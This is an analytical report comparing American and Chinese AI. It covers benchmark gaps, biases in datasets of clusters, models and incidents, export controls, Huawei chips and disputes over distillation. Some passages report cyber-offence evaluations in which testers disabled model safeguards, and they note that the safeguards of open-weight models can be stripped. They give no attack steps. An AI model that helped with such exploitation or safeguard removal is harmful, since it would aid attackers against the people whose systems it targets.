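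One of their tests was ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 76% for the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the victim's computer. K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it for 20 on average.

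In another test, the models had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. But K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models already on the market had done so before, the best of them in seven out of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was built with a way in, so K3's success doesn't mean that it could break into a well-protected bank.

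The testers called the assessment preliminary, and they estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Small differences on that test mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's own report that month and 24% in the joint assessment. The gap between 32% and 76% is too large to be explained by that kind of variation.

### From near-parity to a wider gap

At the end of 2025, CAISI considered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though behind the leading American ones. By summer 2026, most headlines were about China catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and a record low of 6% in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). GLM-5.2 had just reached first place in a ranking for agentic coding, in which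 models carry out programming tasks by themselves.

In September, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, and Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell to about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The state-run newspaper also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who says that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. His estimate is shorter than any of the measured lags, and he does not say which tests he has in mind. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese government research academy, considers Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use, much as CAISI's results suggest.

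Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages are better evidence of a trend than of the size of the gap. ChinaTechNews mentions LiveBench, a ranking based on a mixture of tests, but doesn't explain how the analysts turned scores into a percentage. If they used the same method each month, Chinese models did improve faster on those tests. But a 3% gap could still hide a large difference on hard tasks, as the mathematics results for V4 Pro do.

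Chinese models had already fallen in other rankings by then. Kimi K3 dropped six places on Artificial Analysis's index between July and September. In late November, the best Chinese model on the index was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Kimi's score was 28% lower than Claude's, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between them.

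The 3% and 28% gaps were reported seven weeks apart by different organisations using different tests, so they do not show that the gap grew that much in that time. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware attributes the wider gap to both the new method and a jump in American performance. To separate the two effects, someone would have to score the summer's models with the November method.

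The estimates in months moved much less. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate from Mozilla that put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier, and an Epoch comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. ChinaTalk also estimated six to seven months in December. These estimates are close to Epoch's average of seven months since 2023, so the wider gap in November looks more like a return to normal than a collapse.

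Tom's Hardware also mentions a projected lag of nine months, which assumes that American developers prevent distillation and that chips become harder for Chinese developers to rent. The newest Chinese models, GLM-5.4 and M4, might also change the estimated lag, but independent testers need time to check the developers' claims.

### What the lag means for power

American developers lead on almost every measure here, and their lead is largest on the hardest tasks. For several months at a time, the best American models can do things that no public Chinese model can. This lead matters most where one very capable system is enough, as in breaking into a rival's computers. An analysis of who could carry out the most advanced cyber attack in late 2026 could therefore reasonably start with American companies.

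The American lead in any particular ability is temporary, however. Since 2023, Chinese developers have never needed much more than a year to catch up with a given American level, and have usually needed far less. Chinese models will therefore probably surpass today's best American ones within two years, unless Chinese progress slows sharply. If a law written now took effect in two years, a current list of the companies able to build a model with today's highest capabilities would be out of date before the law applied.

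The lag also overstates how much more an ordinary hacker can do with an American model. CAISI and AISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the hacking tests, to measure the most the models could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3 helped with attacks without such changes, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. AISI warns that capable open-weight models could help attackers exploit flaws before organisations fix them. A lag of four to seven months gives defenders with access to the best American models a limited time to get ahead.

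A lead could become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research, because the company with the best model might improve faster and pull further ahead. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their own models are already speeding up this research, so Chinese developers would benefit too. Epoch's scores showed no widening up to April 2026, when the gap in points was about the same as in December. Any later effect would first appear in the November scores, but these are hard to interpret because the method changed.

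For most users, being several months behind is a smaller drawback. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. DeepSeek charged more for input and less for output. The total cost of completing the tasks both models solved was lower for V4 Pro on five of seven tests, and ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. The Decoder reports that the American programming company Cursor built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight one, which made it much cheaper than what OpenAI and Anthropic offer. OpenAI's Sam Altman, however, wrote that he keeps wanting models to be cheaper and faster, but that "just being smarter is still the most important thing".

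Among models small enough to run on a personal computer, American models have lagged behind Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B scored 20 points on Artificial Analysis's index, and Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, matched that score in late November, several months after Qwen's release. For most of that autumn, the better model for a school that wanted to keep its pupils' data on its own machines would have been Chinese, though both models score far below the frontier.

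Supplying AI takes chips as well as a good model. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the low price of DeepSeek's V4 was irrelevant while the company lacked the chips to serve many customers. That is true of DeepSeek's own service, but other companies can run the model from its published weights. The article also credits American limits on China's computing power with helping to produce a seven-month American lead, but the size of the lead can't by itself show what caused it.

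A comparison of the best two models also does not show how many companies are close behind. On Epoch's index in April 2026, the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within two points of one another. If Moonshot had shut down, the best Chinese score would have fallen from 151.6 to 150.2. This supports Gul's argument that China's strength lies in its many capable developers more than in any one of them.

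Developers behind the frontier can also affect people who never use their models. DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025 cut the value of American technology shares by $1 trillion, according to Gul's article, although all the frontier models were still American.

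## How China drops out of the data

An analyst who wants to count China still depends on data others have collected. Anyone can test a released model, but computing clusters, lesser-known models and AI accidents are harder to count. Each enters a dataset only if somebody reports it, a researcher finds the report and the case fits the dataset's rules. Chinese cases can drop out at any of these steps, and headlines usually give only the final total.

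### Clusters of AI chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 500 large clusters of AI chips, compiled from public sources. Each had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading cluster when it began operating. In March 2025, clusters in the United States had about 75% of the total performance and clusters in China about 15%.

The main search was in English. A program ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" for every 12-day period from 2019 onwards, and a language model extracted cluster names and chip counts. Two analysts also searched in Chinese. Pilz and colleagues withhold the details of that search and don't identify the Chinese clusters, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports have been censored or replaced with malware. Other researchers can ask for the method, but ordinary readers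 can't check which Chinese clusters are in the total.

The dataset covers an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and coverage varies widely between companies. It includes about 43% of the Nvidia H100 chips that Meta says it has, but only 3% of ByteDance's reported chips of that generation and none of Tencent's. The researchers found two Tencent clusters but couldn't determine what hardware they contained. They also left out 30,000 chips that DeepSeek probably owns, because they couldn't tell whether the chips were all in one place. These percentages may be too low, since the dataset includes some Chinese clusters whose performance is known but whose chips are not. Coverage of some American companies is just as poor, and the dataset includes none of Apple's chips.

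Pilz and colleagues nevertheless estimate that they cover China about as well as the United States. For China, they compared their total with one from the market research firm IDC. They found no such total for any other country, so the American estimate relies on reports of how many chips manufacturers made and companies bought.

The comparison with IDC also shows that coverage can change quickly. The dataset covered 10% of IDC's total for China in 2023 and 20% in 2024. As a result, Chinese capacity grew 3.5-fold in the dataset that year but only 1.7-fold in IDC's figures. An analyst using only the dataset would have mistaken better coverage for faster construction.

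### How 5 to 1 becomes 10 to 1

Uneven coverage distorts comparisons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American clusters have 1,000 units of capacity and Chinese clusters have 200, and that a dataset captures 20% of the American capacity and 10% of the Chinese. The dataset would include 200 American units and 20 Chinese units, a ratio of 10 to 1, when the true ratio is 5 to 1.

| | United States | China | Ratio |
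|---|---|---|---|
| True capacity | 1,000 | 200 | 5 to 1 |
| Share captured | 20% | 10% | |
| Capacity in the dataset | 200 | 20 | 10 to 1 |

The dataset's ratio of American to Chinese capacity equals the true ratio multiplied by the share of American capacity it captures and divided by the share of Chinese capacity it captures. Here, a true ratio of 5 and capture rates of 20% for the United States and 10% for China give a ratio of 10 (5 × 20% ÷ 10%). If the dataset captured 10% of both countries' capacity, the ratio would be correct even though 90% of the capacity was missing.

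Anyone who knows both capture rates can correct the distortion by dividing 200 by 20% and 20 by 10%. But calculating a capture rate requires the true total, which the dataset is meant to help estimate.

The same arithmetic shows how uncertain the true ratio is. Pilz and colleagues recorded an American lead of about 5 to 1, with a capture rate somewhere between 10% and 20% for each country. If they captured 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio was 2.5 to 1. If the rates were the other way round, it was 10 to 1. The United States is well ahead in either case, but the data don't show by how much.

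Searching harder for Chinese clusters raises the Chinese capture rate, which makes the ratio more accurate only if that rate was the lower of the two to begin with.

### The TOP500 list

The TOP500 has ranked the world's most powerful supercomputers twice a year since 1993, but owners decide whether to enter their machines. China stopped submitting its fastest machines between 2021 and 2023, depending on the account. The United States had already imposed trade restrictions on several Chinese supercomputing centres. In 2022, a Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations between the two countries.

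Two of the missing machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, appeared in scientific papers written for a supercomputing prize, according to Tom's Hardware. A researcher who read those papers could have corrected the top of the list, but not the lower ranks, where nobody had written about the missing machines. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500, warned in Chik's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that the gap also distorts the list as a historical record.

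In June 2026, LineShine, a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 list of supercomputers in first place. It performed 2.198 quintillion calculations per second, compared with 1.809 quintillion for the American machine El Capitan, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). A ranking of countries by their fastest listed machine would have moved China to first place because one institution submitted an entry.

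A count of machines gives the opposite impression. China had more systems on the TOP500 list than any other country in 2022, but only 30 in June 2026, behind Germany with 41 and the United States with 162, according to *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). Missing submissions probably explain much of that fall, since old machines drop off the list as faster ones join.

The TOP500 is also a poor guide to AI. Its main test uses very precise 64-bit numbers, while developers train AI models with much less precise ones that chips can process faster. On a TOP500 test that allows lower precision, LineShine came fourth, at less than half El Capitan's speed.

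Large American companies rarely enter their AI clusters in the list either. In The Standard's *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California says LineShine would not make the top five if they did. In March 2025, El Capitan had only 22% of the performance of Colossus, the AI cluster of Elon Musk's xAI, according to Pilz and colleagues. Adding the missing Chinese machines but not the missing American ones would make the list a less accurate measure of AI computing power.

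### Which models count as notable

Counts of "notable" AI models depend on how "notable" is defined. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which describes a database of 3,545 models in June 2026, counts a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million (or above 1% of the highest training cost so far, if that is more). A model also qualifies if it achieves the best result on a recognised benchmark or has comparable historical importance. Epoch's staff may add other models they consider equally notable.

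Stanford's AI Index has used Epoch's data for its counts by country, so these rules affect its figures too. One such count, which He and Heeks found in the "AI cold war" literature, compares 61 notable American models with 15 Chinese ones.

The rules don't mention nationality, but each requires evidence. If a company publishes neither its training costs nor its user numbers, its model will probably have to qualify through citations or test results. New models have had little time to collect 5,000 citations, and a new Chinese-language test may not count as a recognised benchmark until it has enough citations or entries, or has appeared in a respected journal or conference.

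Epoch also prefers to list only the version of a model that used the most compute. Alibaba's many small Qwen models therefore add little to China's count, although small models make up most downloads on Hugging Face. The database is better for studying who trains large models than whose models people use.

Epoch AI finds models through news coverage, benchmarks and announcements by leading developers. It usually adds the most prominent ones within days, but others can take months. It acknowledges that its coverage of Chinese models may still be worse despite a special effort, because its team has more trouble finding models through Chinese-language sources, but it doesn't say how many are missing.

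For a study of training compute, Epoch reduced the problem by comparing only the ten leading models in each group at any given time. Further filtering left 49 language models from China and 60 from elsewhere. Researchers are less likely to miss a company's largest model than its minor ones, so this comparison is more reliable than a count of everything in the database. But it can't show how many smaller developers China has.

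Rule changes also make counts harder to compare over time. In 2024, a model needed only 1,000 citations, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*. Before comparing an old count with a new one, an analyst should check that both used the same rule.

### Harms reported in English

Several databases collect reports of harm caused by AI, mostly from the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a case reaches one. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition.

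Small disadvantages at each of these six steps add up. In a made-up example where 80% of cases pass each step in one country and 50% in another, the database would include 26% of the first country's cases and less than 2% of the second's. A dramatic chatbot failure in the United States has a good chance of reaching the database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that quietly penalises people from certain postcodes. In China, censorship can also keep a case out of the news.

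Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, which listed 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. The reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), although some contributors use translation software to cover other languages.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is larger and mostly automated. It takes stories from the news service Event Registry, and language models pick out those that describe harm or a risk of harm. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, which explains the method used before November 2024, refers to more than 150,000 English articles a day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the same number for the current system but does not specify a language. Event Registry has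 long included Chinese-language news, but 51.8% of its articles in a sample were in English, according to *Two Tales of the World* (2016).

The OECD tries to represent countries fairly when it chooses the three articles it uses to write each summary. This can improve the description of an event in Shanghai, but it can't add an event that Event Registry never picked up.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that China accounted for 53 incidents, or 5.9% of the total, in a third database, AIAAIC. This figure doesn't show whether AI does less harm in China or whether fewer cases reach the database.

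Whether an AI incident gets recorded may depend more on language than on the company's origins. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases overrepresent large AI companies that operate in English. Of the private companies the paper mentions, only OpenAI is linked to more incidents than ByteDance's TikTok. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, whose users mostly write in Chinese, would probably attract far fewer reports for the same failures.

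Some researchers deal with the gap by limiting their claims. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children but warns readers not to treat its figures as global. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals, because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. That approach wouldn't have worked for Pilz and colleagues' figures on China, because coverage doubled within a year.

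### Counting too much

Analysts can also overestimate China, especially if they fill gaps in the data with official figures. Chinese announcements of computing capacity often omit the precision of the calculations. The supercomputer El Capitan, for example, is about nine times as fast on a lower-precision test as on a 64-bit one, so adding up figures without checking the precision can greatly inflate the total.

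Some Chinese computing zones publish one total for several sites. An analyst who adds that total to the figures for the individual sites counts the same chips twice. Even a correct total shows only what the chips could do in theory. Poor software or slow connections between chips can make a cluster much less useful for training.

Announced projects cause a similar problem in every country. Pilz and colleagues left 113 planned systems out of their analysis. The planned systems in their dataset would have added 920,000 H100s worldwide to the 830,000 H100s and similar H200s already in operation. Including them would have more than doubled the total with chips that nobody could use yet.

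China has 69.7% of the world's AI patents, according to the figure Okolo and Raji use, but only about 15% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. A company can patent an invention without selling it in a product, and many patents have nothing to do with frontier models. Patent counts can show which inventions companies want to protect, but they are weak evidence of who can build or run the best AI.

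### Choosing an indicator

In all these datasets, recorded data is better evidence than missing data. A verified Chinese cluster shows that China has at least that much capacity, and a confirmed incident shows that a particular harm has happened there. But an empty entry for Tencent doesn't mean the company has no chips.

| Question | Most useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How good are China's best public models? | Independent tests | Results depend on the choice of tests |
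| How much AI computing does China have? | Chip sales, checked against known clusters | Smuggled chips are hard to count |
| Who uses Chinese models? | Scientific papers and token records | Each covers only some users |
| How many companies offer AI products in China? | The official register of generative models | Many entries are minor products |
| What harm does AI do in China? | Chinese-language news and court rulings | Censorship and unreported cases |
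| What does the Chinese government want? | Official plans and targets | Officials may not achieve them |

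## Chips, distillation and whether China's progress is its own

Chinese developers have stayed an average of about seven months behind American ones, with far less compute. American companies attribute this partly to smuggled or rented American chips and to the copying of American models, while Chinese developers credit their own research. Which explanation is right affects how much AI power China would keep if the United States cut off both the chips and the models.

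### What developers do with compute

Developers need compute to train models, serve users and run experiments, which they use to decide what to train. Experiments take most of the compute that AI laboratories pay for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between research, including training, and serving around one billion users. A company with too few chips has to choose between developing a better model for next year and serving more customers now.

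Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The conversion ignores memory and software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in either.

### American and Chinese shares

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The American share was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage* (2026), an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they were less powerful on average.

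These shares are based on where the chips are, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts by owner, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total.

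Estimates of all the computing power Chinese companies can use, at home and abroad, are rougher still. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reported two independent estimates, one that added up all known supplies and one that worked back from what Chinese models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident only that this is right within an order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimates 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The institute expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the 2027 total. For comparison, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million in 2025.

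### What can make up for a tenth of the compute

The gap between individual companies is also large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch looks at three ways a poorer company might keep up: having better ideas, copying other companies' ideas, and training on other companies' models. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

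Epoch doubts that poorer companies have better ideas overall. Scarcity pushes them to take risks, and DeepSeek has invented efficient training methods. But richer companies can test more ideas and pay more for researchers. Some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind most language models, also save more compute as models get larger.

Copying ideas can be quick. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some using several times less compute. But a new training run may take another three months, during which the leaders make further progress. Richer companies can also copy poorer ones, especially those that publish their models.

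Distillation looks more promising. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored only 28.9%, so a small model learns much less. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough for such training, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

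Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Distilled models often do better on particular tests than in general use. Developers still have to build practice tasks on which a model can learn to reason by trial and error.

According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Institute for Progress estimates that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of that gap. Estimating distillation's effect requires knowing how large the lead would be without it. Published papers and researchers who change jobs also help Chinese developers catch up, so the estimate is too high if the institute attributed the whole reduction in the lead to distillation.

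### Restrictions on buying chips

On 7 October 2022, the United States issued its first broad rules against selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A year later it closed some of the gaps. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new rules covered less powerful chips and more types of equipment, and extended licensing to 43 countries through which chips might reach China.

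In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip controls that exempted certain allies. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

President Trump loosened the controls on China itself in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there. The H200 is older than Nvidia's best chips but much better than anything China makes. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has considered licence applications case by case. According to ServerNews, exporters must prove that American customers don't lose out, Chinese buyers must have procedures for complying with the controls, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States.

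The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the new policy could allow up to one million chips. That many chips would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would exceed everything China could make before 2028 or 2029.

These figures describe what the United States might permit, not what China received. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China when it reportedly moved production capacity to newer chips for American customers. The Chinese government also limits purchases. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that regulators told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. In May 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said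 the company had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could get around the ban on buying chips by renting them in other countries, which was generally legal. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute and about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in larger clusters. Most of the known sites are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

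On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on such arrangements, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives a Chinese company access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The limit applies to companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and data centres that share work are counted together. The rule can also cover chips already in place if a data centre starts using them for a Chinese customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

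Under the US export rule for advanced AI chips, the government presumes that a supplier knew about a prohibited use if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

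The rule requires licences but doesn't ban rentals, and the department will decide each case separately. Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for an app's users, are exempt. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance is probably the main customer of DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites. If the department reads the exemption broadly, much of the rented compute could therefore need no licence.

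Politics also makes enforcement uncertain. The US government is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, diverted some of them to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

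In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule blocks would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require blocking somewhat more than half of the rented compute. ChinaTalk expects the rule to delay China's AI models less than its compute, because Chinese developers can distil American models.

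### Reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The first reports of delays came on 26 November. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times that cites unnamed sources. Two people confirmed the missed date, but only one gave a cause, attributing it partly to American companies getting better at blocking distillation.

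Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. But the Reuters story says only that the new rule could cause further delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule is also unlikely to have caused the missed November date, since it had been in force for a week and gave existing operators 90 days to apply for licences.

Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent compute abroad. One person familiar with its operations said the company expected the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all foreign compute. That person estimated that Kimi K4 might then appear around the middle of 2027. This is a worst-case forecast, and Moonshot was looking for chips to rent in Europe.

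The rule is already affecting some trade. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, according to the Financial Times. ChinaTalk reports that the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung also paused some shipments to Chinese companies, because another part of the rule tightens checks on chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers.

Distillation safeguards and a shortage of rented chips should affect different models. Lin (2026), in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who expects the safeguards to slow post-training, and so the smaller updates between flagships. The chip shortage would mainly delay the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. If he is right, the rule's main effect will not appear until 2027.

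### Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main substitute for Nvidia's. Epoch AI (2026) compares the two companies' output and leading chips for 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak calculations per second, at low precision | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
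| Data read from memory per second | 4 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

By Epoch's figures, Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but they will provide less than 4% as much computing power. That is still far from negligible. A 13-fold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't be enough to reach half of Nvidia's output.

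The comparison also depends on whether the chips are used for training or for serving users. Training relies heavily on raw computing speed, and Nvidia offers over three times as much of it per dollar. When a model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar. Ascend chips are therefore a better substitute for Nvidia's in serving users than in training, although Nvidia's better software widens its advantage in practice.

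Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips, and Chinese factories produce little of it. Epoch estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers. Many of its 2025 chips also contained processors from TSMC in Taiwan. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its compute output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

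Chinese factories also produce a higher share of defective chips. At SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, about 26% of chips made with the most advanced process work, compared with 90% at TSMC, according to a Center for a New American Security estimate cited by Heffernan. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, putting 384 in one system compared with Nvidia's 72. Even so, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

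Switching chips also means rewriting software. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software to CANN, Huawei's open-source equivalent. This takes a lot of work because software for Chinese chips is buggy, unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

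Running a model on Ascend chips doesn't show that a company can train one on them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. Chan thinks the real test of China's progress is how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin also quotes, calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

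### Electricity and researchers

China has plenty of electricity to run inefficient chips. Heffernan argues that energy will decide the contest, since China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

But Heffernan estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. If so, China's immediate problem is a lack of good chips. Qian points out that industry also uses almost two thirds of China's electricity. Electricity could matter more later if power shortages leave American chips idle while Chinese factories make better ones.

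Chinese developers are also short of top researchers. Qian cites a group of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were in the United States in 2019, of whom 87 have stayed. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, according to Qian. Qian also reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff and that salaries at leading Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of American ones. Epoch finds a smaller difference for junior researchers, who earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

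The flow of researchers to the United States seems to be weakening. *The battle for AI hegemony* (Financial Express, 2026) cites Stanford figures showing that the number of AI scholars of all nationalities moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. This is consistent with the finding about the 87, who had already settled in America by 2019. A student who graduated in Hangzhou in 2023 and joined DeepSeek would appear in neither figure. The United States could therefore keep the researchers it has and still lose much of the next generation.

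### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, the Trump administration accused Chinese developers of copying American models. Beijing rejected American charges of aggressive and malicious distillation, ServerNews reports. That same month, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to Lin, OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

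Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, not from distillation. According to Heffernan, China's embassy said accusations that Moonshot used distillation and restricted chips were entirely unfounded. Z.ai didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about the delay to its model.

Moonshot's explanation and the American accusation could both be at least partly true. A model could have an original architecture, or design, and still be trained on Claude's answers, which is distillation. Investigators would need several kinds of evidence to tell how much each contributed.

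Anthropic's and OpenAI's records can show who sent unusual numbers of requests and whether the requests looked like an attempt to collect training data, but not what anyone did with the answers. Both companies also compete with the accused and want stricter controls, so an independent auditor should check the records.

Documents from the Chinese side avoid that conflict of interest. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. This is good evidence that Chinese developers use distillation, but it doesn't show how much a particular flagship model gained from it. One of Reuters' later sources said that Moonshot had begun distilling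 from Google's and Meta's models.

To measure the gains, researchers could train several small models on the same budget, some with the new architecture and some without, with half of each group also trained on an American model's answers. The differences in their scores would show how much the architecture and the answers each contribute. The result might not hold for a model a thousand times larger, but it would be better evidence than either side's claims.

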